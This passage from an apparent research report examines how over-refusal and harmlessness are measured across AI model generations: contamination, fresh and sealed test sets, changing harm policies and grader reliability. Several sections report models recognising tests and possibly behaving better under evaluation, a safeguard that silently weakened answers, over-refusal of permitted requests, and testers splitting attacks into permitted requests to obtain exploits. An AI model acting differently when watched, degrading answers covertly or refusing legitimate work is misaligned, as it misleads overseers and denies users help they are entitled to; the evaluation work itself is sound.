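If nobody can reliably tell whether a model has seen a prompt, evaluators can write new ones. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *RefusalBench* for generating a new test at every evaluation. Their test concerns a different kind of refusal, in which a model should decline to answer because the documents it was given are flawed, but they intend the argument to apply more widely.

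They compare a fixed test of n prompts with a series of fresh tests of m prompts each. Let ε be the largest acceptable error, and let Δ be the most that the quantity of interest has drifted from what the fixed test originally measured. They prove two limits:

- The chance that the fixed test is ever wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²), provided that Δ is smaller than ε.
- The chance that any of the fresh tests is wrong by more than ε is at most the sum, over all rounds, of 2 exp(−2mε²).

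The second limit does not include drift. When Δ exceeds ε, a large fixed test will almost certainly be wrong by more than ε, and adding prompts makes that more certain. Likewise, in the contamination example above, a test with a million prompts would still give 6% instead of 10%.

The proof assumes that each batch is an independent random sample of the cases one wants to measure, and that the scores correctly reflect the intended behaviour. It also keeps the model fixed while the population of test cases changes, whereas with memorisation the test stays fixed and the model changes. The proof therefore describes a test that goes out of date better than one that a model has learned, although fresh prompts help with both.

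The guarantee would also require many prompts, about 26,500 per round to keep the error within one percentage point over five rounds with 95% confidence. That figure allows for the worst case. When the over-refusal rate is near 2%, about 750 prompts give a margin of one point in a single round.

Generated prompts can also be faulty. Several language models all had to approve each item in RefusalBench, yet a human expert rejected 7% of a sample from one version and 12% from the other. As with OR-Bench's mislabelled prompts, errors at that rate would obscure the differences between recent models.

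#### What changed when researchers used fresh prompts

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) directly compared fixed over-refusal prompts with fresh ones. A language model chose topics, drew background from Wikipedia and wrote harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Automated checks removed unsuitable questions, and three small open models tried the rest so that the question-writing model could adjust the difficulty. The researchers then selected 684 prompts, favouring those on which models disagreed and those least like existing tests. Two people independently checked 200 of them, and both judged 198 to be harmless.

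The fixed scores came from an existing leaderboard that combines XSTest, OR-Bench and two other tests. Among 14 models in the main comparison, GPT-4o fell from third to ninth and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third. Over a larger group, the fixed and fresh tests put 82% of model pairs in the same order. Independent batches of fresh prompts gave the same order for about 93% of pairs, so drawing new prompts explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

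These changes in rank don't show that the models had memorised the fixed tests. All 14 models answered a larger share of the fresh prompts than of the fixed ones, whereas contamination should make the fixed prompts easier. GPT-4o fell six places even though the share of prompts it answered rose from 94.4% to 96.1%, because other models gained more. The fresh prompts were evidently easier, and they may also have covered different subjects.

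XSTest alone had no clear relationship with the fresh results. Its rank correlation with them was −0.16, compared with 0.60 for OR-Bench, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Contamination could explain XSTest's weak correlation, but so could saturation or a difference in what the questions cover.

### Comparing the gap across generations

A gap between one model's scores on old and fresh prompts mixes contamination with difficulty. Comparing that gap between two generations is more useful. If the fresh prompts are easier or harder by the same amount for both models, the difference in difficulty cancels:

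extra inflation in the new model = (fresh − fixed) for the new model − (fresh − fixed) for the old model

Here "fresh" and "fixed" are over-refusal rates. In the example at the start of this section, the new model has a gap of four percentage points (10% − 6%). An uncontaminated old model that refuses 10% of each set has no gap, so the estimate is also four points.

The figures from Deniz and colleagues allow this calculation for real models. They tested several companies' smaller models, including two generations of Claude Haiku.

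| Older and newer model | Over-refusal on fixed tests | Over-refusal on fresh prompts | Estimated extra inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8%, 17.7% | 32.2%, 3.2% | −13.9 points |
| Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 Fast | 5.6%, 11.7% | 1.6%, 0.4% | −7.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 5.4%, 14.7% | 0.3%, 2.0% | −7.6 points |

Contamination that affected mainly the newer models would make these estimates positive. All three are negative, so there is no sign of it here. The fixed tests may even have understated progress. Between the two Haiku models, over-refusal fell by 15 points on the fixed tests and by 29 on the fresh prompts. For Grok, the generation that refuses more on the fixed tests refuses less on the fresh prompts.

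The calculation is least reliable near zero, where a model has little room to improve. In log-odds, the newer Gemma model did worse on the fresh prompts than the fixed tests would predict, which reverses the sign of its estimate. But the fresh rates are based on only about 2 refusals for the older model and 14 for the newer one, so neither version of the estimate means much. The fixed scores also came from the leaderboard rather than a new run, and a difference in graders could affect them.

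A gap comparison needs many prompts because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 250 prompts in each set, the number of safe questions in XSTest, the margin of error in the example above would be about seven points, so a test designer could easily miss the four-point inflation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the designer would need about 1,600 prompts in each set. Fewer may be enough if the two models tend to refuse the same prompts.

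The comparison also can't reveal contamination that affected both generations equally. That matters less for a claim of progress, although both measured over-refusal rates would be too low. It can't detect training on prompts generated by the test's own method either. If that method is public, a developer can use it to produce thousands of training examples, and the model will do well on both old and fresh prompts. Testing whether the improvement is more general would require harmless requests from a different source.

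### Sealed sets

An evaluator can also test every generation on a sealed set, a private block of prompts like the one suggested earlier. Private prompts can still end up in training data. Testing a closed model normally means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on them. If the developer also wrote the test, outsiders have to trust the developer to keep the prompts from the people who train the model.

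MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, has both public and private questions. Anthropic used the public ones to test Sonnet 5, which lied in 3.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. That may be a real improvement, but results on the private questions would have been better evidence.

An evaluator could split the sealed set at random, use one part at each release and keep the rest for later. A much lower over-refusal rate on the used prompts than on the unused ones would suggest a leak. Similar rates would not rule out training on the same general pattern.

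### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test, even if its training data contained nothing like that prompt. Writing new prompts and keeping them secret doesn't prevent this, because an alarming question with no conversation before it may look like a test even if it is new.

Anthropic reported a substantial rise in recognition of tests for Sonnet 5. Another model put Sonnet 5 through scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour in about 2,900 simulated investigations. Sonnet 5 speculated to a notable degree that it might be in a test in about 6% of the transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic says the effects on behaviour have so far been modest but that the trend deserves close attention. The results are not comparable with those for Mythos 5 because Anthropic had changed the investigating model since the Fable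 5 and Mythos 5 card.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore recorded Sonnet 5's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on matched prompts that didn't, and used the difference as a signal of recognition. It also asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. These methods showed that Sonnet 5 could tell fully synthetic conversations from real ones. On some measures, it could not distinguish scenarios based on real sessions, or tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), from real ones.

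A count of remarks about testing can also mislead in the other direction, because it can rise simply when a model refuses more often. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and new ways of phrasing them, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about being tested.

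#### How recognition could bias a comparison

Suppose that two generations both respond harmlessly to 97% of harmful requests in ordinary use and to 99.5% when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 5% of the test prompts and the newer one recognises 50%. Their measured harmless response rates would be:

- Older model: 0.05 × 99.5% + 0.95 × 97% = 97.1%
- Newer model: 0.50 × 99.5% + 0.50 × 97% = 98.3%

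The newer model appears more than a point better, although users would see no difference. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 on the API is about that size.

At the recognition rate reported for Sonnet 5, the effect would be much smaller. If the model had recognised 6% of the harmful prompts in the API test and responded harmlessly to all of them, its harmless-response rate on the rest would be about 96.4%, compared with the reported 96.65% overall. But the 6% comes from long, extreme scenarios rather than single-turn requests, and it excludes cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

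The effect on over-refusal is harder to predict. A model that mistakes an alarming but innocent question for a test of harmlessness may refuse it there but answer it in ordinary use, which makes the measured over-refusal rate too high. If the model recognises the question as a test of over-refusal, the measured rate may be too low. A rise in recognition could therefore exaggerate progress on harmlessness and hide progress on over-refusal.

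The most practical check is to compare the generations on anonymised requests from real conversations, with the surrounding messages included, and see whether the difference is the same as on the standard prompts. If the newer model's advantage shrinks, the model may be recognising the standard prompts as a test, but real requests also differ in subject and difficulty. Rewriting the test requests in the style of real messages keeps the subject the same, though it may change how harmful a request seems. The model's written reasoning can reveal some cases of recognition, but the model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

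## Whether harmful and harmless still mean the same thing

A request treated as harmful for one model can be treated as harmless for the next. In June 2026, the safeguards around Claude Fable 5 often blocked people who asked the model to look for security flaws in source code. Fable 5.1, released in September, will look for them for anyone who asks. Anthropic reasons that searching source code mostly helps defenders. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which mostly help attackers who lack the source code.

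A harm policy is the written rules for deciding which requests and responses count as harmful. If the policy changes between releases, a model's score can change even if its behavior doesn't. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer searches for flaws in source code than Fable 5 did. A new rule was meant to reduce those blocks, so the drop doesn't show that the classifiers got better at telling attackers from defenders. The drop in blocks on plainly defensive work, such as patching known flaws, is better evidence of that improvement.

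### New categories and the average

An overall score is an average over a list of subjects. Anthropic added high-yield explosives to its list in February 2026, which brought it to 15, and its cards since May have covered 16. Suppose a model refuses 0.2% of harmless prompts in each of 15 areas and 6% in a sixteenth that the test doesn't cover. Its over-refusal rate is 0.20%. If the developer adds the sixteenth area at equal weight, the rate becomes

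(15 × 0.2% + 6%) / 16 = 0.56%

The published rate has nearly tripled, and no user would notice any difference.

A new area can also hide an improvement. Suppose the next model refuses 0.15% of harmless prompts in the 15 older areas and 5% in the new one. It is better in every area, but its rate across all 16 is 0.45%, more than double its predecessor's launch score of 0.20%.

Something like this may have happened to Opus 4.5, whose over-refusal rate rose from 0.23% at launch to about 0.72% in February, even with the new Hindi prompts excluded. If all areas had equal weight and the model still refused 0.23% of prompts in the 14 older ones, it would have had to refuse about 7.6% of the explosives prompts to reach that average. That is plausible, since Anthropic found that the next model, Opus 4.6, was more cautious about explosives than about other subjects. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% of the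 harder harmless prompts, and Anthropic says one likely reason is that they did not cover explosives. If it refused standard prompts on other subjects at that same rate, its 0.37% average on standard English prompts would imply a refusal rate of about 5% on explosives, though the two sets of prompts also differed in style.

The remedy is to publish a rate for each area, so that readers can apply one mix to both models:

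over-refusal rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the model's rate in an area and w is that area's share of the mix, with the shares adding up to 1. If the older model was never tested in one of the areas, the evaluator has to test it there or leave the area out for both models. A mining company might decide that a fifth of its sensitive questions concern explosives. It would then get 1.36% and 1.12% for the two invented models above, and the newer model would correctly come out ahead.

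Rates for single areas are noisy. If Anthropic had divided its standard prompts evenly among the areas in February, each would have had about 200 harmless prompts, and a refusal rate of 6% would have had a margin of error of about three points.

Test categories follow a developer's public rules, so a dated change to those rules is a useful sign that the categories may have changed too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025), which took effect that September, added a section prohibiting attacks on computers and networks. It also loosened the rules on politics. According to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, Anthropic replaced a blanket ban on political content with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses after users complained that the old rules hampered legitimate research and writing.

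A new category of harmful request may not show up as refusals. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, citing a concern about speeding up AI development as a whole, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. At first, this safeguard made the model's answers worse without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Developers and researchers objected, and Anthropic has since modified it. An over-refusal test would probably have counted the deliberately weakened answers as help.

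### Lines that move within a category

Harmlessness tests can cover the same subjects from one generation to the next while the rule for one of them changes. Illegal drugs are the hardest case in Anthropic's recent system cards. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 still tended to give specific guidance on drug use, as harm reduction, if it judged that the person would go ahead anyway. The company says the line between harm reduction and enablement is particularly hard to draw, and that it is still refining it in its training and policy guidance.

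A comparison can depend on whether the policy counts harm-reduction advice as harmful. On the API, Sonnet 5 scored about a point worse than Sonnet 4.6, mainly because of what Anthropic describes as harm-reduction advice. If the 16 areas had equal weight and drugs accounted for the whole gap, Sonnet 5 would have been about 17 points worse on drugs. A policy that accepted such advice would remove most of the gap without any change in either model.

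In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents the revision as giving people more freedom to explore and create while still guarding against real harm. According to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, OpenAI had previously prohibited all sexual content, and the new version prohibited only sexual content involving minors. OpenAI did not move to relax ChatGPT itself until eight months later. During those months, refusing to write erotic fiction for an adult, which was correct under the old rule, was arguably an over-refusal under the new one.

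Small changes in wording matter too. The blogger thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the earlier version required models not to "promote, facilitate or engage" in illegal activity, while the revised one requires them not to actively do things that violate the law. A model that explains how people evade a regulation might be facilitating a crime without breaking any law itself. Other rules might still forbid the answer, but a grader applying only this rule could reach a different verdict under the new wording.

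The line between harmful and harmless sometimes depends on the reviewer's judgement. In February, Anthropic compared how two models handled an ambiguous question about which groups of people a chemical agent would affect fastest. Opus 4.5 treated it as a question about emergency medicine and answered, while Opus 4.6 refused because the wording suggested that someone was choosing targets. Anthropic presents the refusal as more careful handling, but notes that the information is standard in emergency training. Another reviewer could reasonably have called the refusal an over-refusal.

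### When a stronger model makes the same help more dangerous

A vague or mistaken answer about breaking into a network gives an attacker little help, but a capable agent might carry out the attack. Anthropic justified its 2025 cyber prohibitions by rapid advances in what agents can do. When it released Fable 5, it cited the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology as the reason for new classifiers.

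Standards can therefore differ between two models on sale at the same time. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks. If Fable 5.1 blocks a harmless request that Opus 5 answers, this is weak evidence that Fable 5.1's safeguards are worse at recognising harm, since Anthropic set them to be more cautious.

Whether a prompt counts as harmful can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use and benign tiers, and treats the middle tier as harmful only for users with general access. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary of the rules that took effect on November 12, 2026, describes a programme that lets researchers apply for adjusted safeguards for authorised dual-use work. For prompts in the middle tier, graders can't tell whether a refusal is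 correct unless the test specifies the user's level of access.

Progress can also make some kinds of help seem less harmful, because a new model seems to add little danger by giving help that older models already give. Each generation could then be used to excuse the next. Anthropic addresses this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Similarly, in its system prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model not to justify help with weapons by saying the information is public.

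### Scoring both generations under both policies

An evaluator who has kept the responses can label both models' answers twice, once under the old harm policy and once under the new one. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and a new policy reclassifies 50 of the harmful prompts as harmless. The older model refuses all 50 and its successor answers all 50. On the other prompts, each model gives harmful help on 10 of the 950 harmful ones and refuses 5 of the 1,000 harmless ones. Each cell below gives the harmless response rate, then the over-refusal rate.

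| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 99.0% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 5.2% |
| Successor | 94.0% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 0.5% |

Under the old policy, the successor gives harmful help six times as often as the older model, but it is a large Pareto improvement under the new one. The launch scores are nearly identical, at 99.0% and 0.5% for the older model and 98.9% and 0.5% for the successor, because each model was scored under the policy of its day.

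Developers train each model to follow the policy they have at the time, so scoring under that policy favours that model. A successor that wins only under the new policy may have learned the new rules without getting better at recognising harm. If it also wins under the old policy, which favours its predecessor, the claim of progress is much stronger. If the two policies give different results, the developer should report both and describe the kinds of response that account for the difference. These responses are usually few enough for people to check by hand. In the example there are only 100, two for each disputed prompt.

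Anthropic has made this kind of check by argument. When it reworded the weapons threshold in the spring of 2026, it called the change a clarification and said that its reasons for clearing earlier models would still hold under the new wording. An argument may be enough for a yes-or-no verdict when the model is far from the threshold, but it can't settle a comparison between scores that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

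The policy also has to specify whether it applies to single requests or whole projects. The security firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic found that one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that were each permitted. Four of these attacks produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Judging each request separately would therefore miss Fable 5.1's contribution to four exploits, although Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without it.

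### Whether graders follow the policy they are given

Labelling every response twice by hand is slow, so most evaluators would rather give a grader model each policy in turn. This works only if the grader applies the policy rather than the sense of harm it acquired in training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether graders do this, using 13 of them, including general-purpose models and three built for safety.

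The graders mainly had to label users' requests as safe or unsafe. Human annotators had recorded the subject of each request, so the researchers could work out the right label under any policy. They tried two altered policies:

- The first made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- The second made every mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even neutral information.

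On 779 examples in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Removing the original policy from the instructions made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the graders had been relying mostly on their own sense of harm from the start.

When Alloula and colleagues gave the graders an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most labelled the sports examples correctly, so they were not simply bad at following instructions. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya mislabelled between 15% and 45% of the dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport, which the policy counted as safe. This matters for Anthropic's comparisons because its graders are Claude models.

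The researchers also tested the altered definitions without any mention of safety, asking the graders to sort requests into "class 1" and "class 2". With this neutral wording, the graders changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still less often than they should have. How well a grader followed a new policy was also unrelated to its accuracy under the ordinary one. A developer could therefore find excellent agreement between a grader and human labels, yet the grader might hardly respond when the policy changes.

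If a grader makes only a third of the changes a new policy requires, scores under the old and new policies will look too similar. In the example above, the grader would move about 17 of the 50 disputed prompts to the harmless group. Under the new policy, the older model's over-refusal rate would then be 2.2% instead of 5.2%, and the successor's harmless response rate would be 95.6% instead of 98.9%. The successor would seem to have traded safety for helpfulness, even though it had lost no safety under the new policy.

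The researchers' altered policies were blunt and clashed with what models usually learn. Real updates tend to be narrower, and a developer may have trained its grader on its own rules. But a grader is trained on the rules in force at the time, so it may lean towards the old policy when an evaluator needs it to apply the new one.

To get round this, the grader could record facts instead of verdicts, such as the subject of a request, whether the response named a dose, and whether it worked on source code or a compiled program. A short program could then apply each policy to those records. This follows Alloula and colleagues' account of grading, in which the grader first works out what a request contains and then maps it to a label. Their results suggest that the second step causes most of the problems. The recorded facts could still be wrong, so people should check a sample, especially in disputed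 cases.

### A frozen policy or a current one

People who favour a frozen policy can point out that the developer writes the rules, trains the model on them and then grades it. If the rules can change with every release, a model that has become less cautious can appear to have become more helpful with no loss of harmlessness, as in the table above. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but only a fixed standard would show how much the rules had changed in total over several years.

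The case for a current policy is that harm itself changes. A test frozen under the rules of early 2024 would reward models for refusing adult fiction and might barely cover agents that attack networks. A model could improve on it every year while becoming more dangerous in use. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already included a promise to update the rules as technology and its risks evolved, and the company repeats that promise in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* today. Its changes have also gone in both directions, sometimes in the same update, which doesn't fit the suspicion that developers only loosen rules to flatter their models. (A mixture of changes can flatter a model too, if each one happens to match how the model already behaves.)

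Saved responses from a past test can be scored under both the old rules and today's, so nobody has to choose between them. A buyer should care most about today's rules or, better, their own. Readers who want to know whether a new generation is really better should give more weight to the old rules, because those don't favor the new model.

A developer could also link scores across generations, as statistical offices do when they update the basket of goods behind an inflation index. It would score each new model and its predecessor under the policy then in force and add up the changes. But each comparison would use the newer policy, which favours the newer model, so the total would probably overstate progress. Using the older policy in each comparison would tend to understate it. Publishing both totals would give a rough range.

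An outside body could keep the frozen policy so that no developer controlled it. Alloula and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others have already helped write a common list of 13 hazard categories for benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. A shared list would settle which subjects to cover, but evaluators would still have to agree on what counts as harmful within each subject, including whether advice on a safer dose does.

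## Studies that used one fixed test on successive models

Since 2025, several research groups have run successive models through one fixed test. Only some of them scored responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the others can't tell better judgement from a change in caution.

### OpenAI's safe-completion study

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Earlier models such as o3 learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The newer method, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, judges the answer instead. During training, one reward model scores each response for safety (s) and another scores it for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the model receives

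reward = h × s

A clearly harmful answer gets no credit, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. A refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative can get more. The method is meant for dual-use requests, which could come from an innocent person or a malicious one. In the paper's example, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks, but flatly refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious.

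OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-5 Thinking is both safer and more helpful than o3. The researchers ran both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit behaviour. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. Graders marked each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher on both safety and helpfulness in all three groups, and its safety lead was 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

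This comparison can't show that the new training method caused the improvement, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. To isolate the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on benign and malicious ones. Its helpfulness was slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher on malicious ones. The method therefore seems to explain some of the safety gain on dual-use prompts. The 10-point safety gain on malicious prompts appeared only in the comparison with o3, so it probably came more from GPT-5's other improvements, or from the method working better on a stronger model.

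The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal. A flat refusal gets 1 on the helpfulness scale, safety advice gets 2, and a useful alternative can get 3, so a model trained to add advice and alternatives will score higher even on requests it should still decline. The small gain on benign prompts is a closer measure of what this report calls over-refusal, though the study gives no over-refusal rate.

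#### Helpfulness averaged over safe responses only

The researchers left unsafe responses out of the helpfulness averages so that a model would get no credit for useful but harmful answers. As a result, the two averages can cover different prompts. Suppose both models answer 80 of 100 prompts safely and fully, scoring 4 each time. On the other 20, the old model refuses and scores 1, while the new one gives harmful answers, which are left out:

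- Old model: (80 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 3.4
- New model: (80 × 4) / 80 = 4.0

The new model appears more helpful only because its worst answers are left out of the average. The same bias can also make a new model appear less helpful. If the old model gives the 20 harmful answers and the new one gives safe, partial answers that score 2, the old model averages 4.0 and the new one 3.6.

GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, so the study may have understated its gain in helpfulness. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts, so the bias from excluding unsafe answers should be small. One exception is malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion version was slightly less safe and the exclusion may have inflated its helpfulness score. Averaging over only the prompts that both models answered safely would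 remove most of this bias.

#### The change of policy, and the human raters

OpenAI had also loosened its rule on illicit behaviour. Under the old rule, models had to refuse anything that closely resembled advice for wrongdoing. The new rule allows broad overviews but prohibits "meaningful facilitation", help that makes a harmful act materially easier. OpenAI trained o3 before this change, so grading under the new rule would favour GPT-5.

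A separate test with human raters avoids this problem. Three to five people compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, against 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful 56% of the time and o3 more helpful 32% of the time. For the controlled pair, they judged 90% and 87% of the responses safe, and found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the other version 30% of the time. These comparisons include the unsafe responses, so they also avoid the selection problem. If anything, they could favour o3, because raters could credit it for harmful answers that were useful.

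Unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe responses than o3, and 14.7% of them were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the study, and the human results combine benign, dual-use and malicious requests. Even so, the results are good evidence that GPT-5 Thinking was both more helpful and more harmless than o3 on ordinary, sensitive requests.

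### OpenAI's models as agents

Plaut also ran commercial models on the same 144 agent tasks to collect data for the training experiment described in the first section. These runs serve as a fixed test of successive OpenAI models. Most of the requests were legitimate, but a model could cause harm by acting too hastily, for example by guessing a patient's new dosage without asking. Two graders, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every model from 0 to 3. Each cell gives the Qwen grader's score, then GPT-5 mini's.

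| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.44 / 2.06 | 1.54 / 1.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.46 / 2.44 | 1.90 / 1.58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.52 / 2.63 | 2.44 / 2.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.60 / 2.56 | 1.77 / 1.34 |
| GPT-5 | 2.49 / 2.66 | 2.62 / 2.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.60 / 2.48 | 2.51 / 2.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.49 / 2.68 | 2.40 / 2.12 |

The small models improved on both scores at every step, according to both graders. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, safety rose by about 0.9 points, while helpfulness fell slightly according to one grader and rose slightly according to the other. Safety then fell slightly with each of the next two releases. Plaut gives no margins of error for these scores, so the small changes may be noise, but the rise in safety at GPT-5 is far larger.

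These results also come closer than most to showing that a frontier moved. Among the 28 models and variants in Plaut's tables, no model outside the GPT-5 family scored above 1.90 on safety with the Qwen grader or above 1.72 with the GPT-5 mini grader. The last four GPT-5 models in the table above all scored at least 2.40 with Qwen and 2.12 with GPT-5 mini, and they were about as helpful as GPT-4.1. The tables include no Claude or Gemini models, so another developer may have reached a similar combination of scores earlier.

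GPT-5 mini was grading itself and related models, but the same jump appeared in the Qwen grader's scores. Another possible explanation is that the GPT-5 models reason before they act, while GPT-4.1 doesn't. Plaut ran several Qwen 3 models with thinking on and off, which gives some idea of the effect. Thinking raised helpfulness in all ten comparisons and safety in nine, but never raised safety by more than 0.29 points, so it could explain part of the gain but probably not all of it. The tasks have been public since 2023, so they may also have been in the newer models' training data.

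### Open models from Meta and Alibaba

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with openly published weights, including successive generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of text about demographic groups. One of the collections, ToxiGen, contains about 250,000 machine-written statements, half of them toxic. The table gives the harmless response rate, then the over-refusal rate, in percent, for models of similar size.

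| Model | OR-Bench | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.00 / 10.38 | 99.97 / 6.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.70 / 11.12 | 99.95 / 17.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.54 / 3.67 | 99.89 / 8.61 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 95.70 / 0.85 | 99.98 / 3.24 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 99.67 / 2.91 | 99.98 / 2.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.84 / 0.80 | 99.99 / 3.32 |

Qwen shows the clearest gain. Between versions 1.5 and 2.5, harmful answers to OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts fell from about 28 to one, while over-refusal stayed level. Qwen 2, the version in between, achieved most of that reduction by refusing over three times as many harmless prompts as Qwen 1.5. Qwen 2.5 kept the reduction without the extra refusals. On XSTest, over-refusal fell from 2.44% in Qwen 1.5 to 0.44% in Qwen 2.5, and neither version gave any harmful answers. ToxiGen results barely changed because there was already almost no harmful output to reduce.

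Whether Llama improved depends on the test. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by almost two thirds. The number of harmful answers rose from zero to three, which could easily be chance. On ToxiGen, the newer model did worse on both scores. Meta seems to have reduced its models' sensitivity to alarming words, but not to mentions of ethnic and religious groups. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a person who said they were proud to be Jewish.

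Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal and compliance are stable across generations of a model family. Qwen's low over-refusal fits this conclusion fairly well, but Llama's OR-Bench results fit it poorly.

The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the harm figures. The two graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, gave very similar over-refusal rates (a correlation of 0.990) but often disagreed about harmful answers (0.356). On ToxiGen, the Qwen grader found ten times as much harm in Llama 3.1's answers as the Llama grader did, 1.12% against 0.11%. The table uses the Llama grader, so Qwen's improvement can't come from a grader favouring its own family, but the small rise in harm for Llama on ToxiGen means little. (The paper's human check can't settle which grader is right. In 50 cases where the graders supposedly disagreed, a researcher agreed with one of them 47 times and with the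 other 41 times, which is impossible if they disagreed in all 50.)

Contamination could also have helped the newer models, since Llama 2 came out before XSTest and OR-Bench and Qwen 2.5 after both.

### Seventy-two models controlling a simulated robot

The largest study with both scores, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), tested models on controlling a robot in a simulated hospital room. Nakao and Takemoto used a language model to help write 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 then turned each one into a harmless instruction with similar wording and length, and graded the responses to both sets. A response counted as a violation if it broke at least one principle of medical ethics, and as an over-refusal if it explicitly refused a harmless instruction.

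Newer models tended to commit fewer violations, with a rank correlation of −0.612 between release date and violation rate. Nakao and Takemoto don't report how over-refusal changed with release date. Across all 72 models, violations and over-refusal were almost uncorrelated (−0.099), and they take this as evidence that low violation rates don't come from refusing everything.

The Claude and Gemini families, however, each showed a strong trade-off between violations and over-refusal, with correlations of −0.893 across seven Claude models and −0.821 across seven Gemini models. Claude had the lowest average violation rate of any family, at 13.5%, but two of its newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, refused 33.5% and 25.9% of the harmless instructions. Google seems to have moved the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% of the harmless instructions and later Gemini models refused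 far fewer, but the trade-off suggests that they also tended to commit more violations.

In Anthropic's February cards, the same two Claude models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. A model that judges questions well may still judge instructions to a robot poorly, or may distrust an instruction when the robot's abilities are unclear. In either case, an improvement on a developer's chat test may not carry over to a product that controls a robot.

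The study has other limitations. Models from the GPT family wrote, rewrote and graded almost everything, and the researchers checked only 45 of the grader's harm judgements by hand. They turned thinking off for every model that allowed it, so customers who use thinking may see different results. Each correlation within a family is based on seven models, which differ in size as well as age.

### Studies that scored only harm

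#### Eight multimodal models

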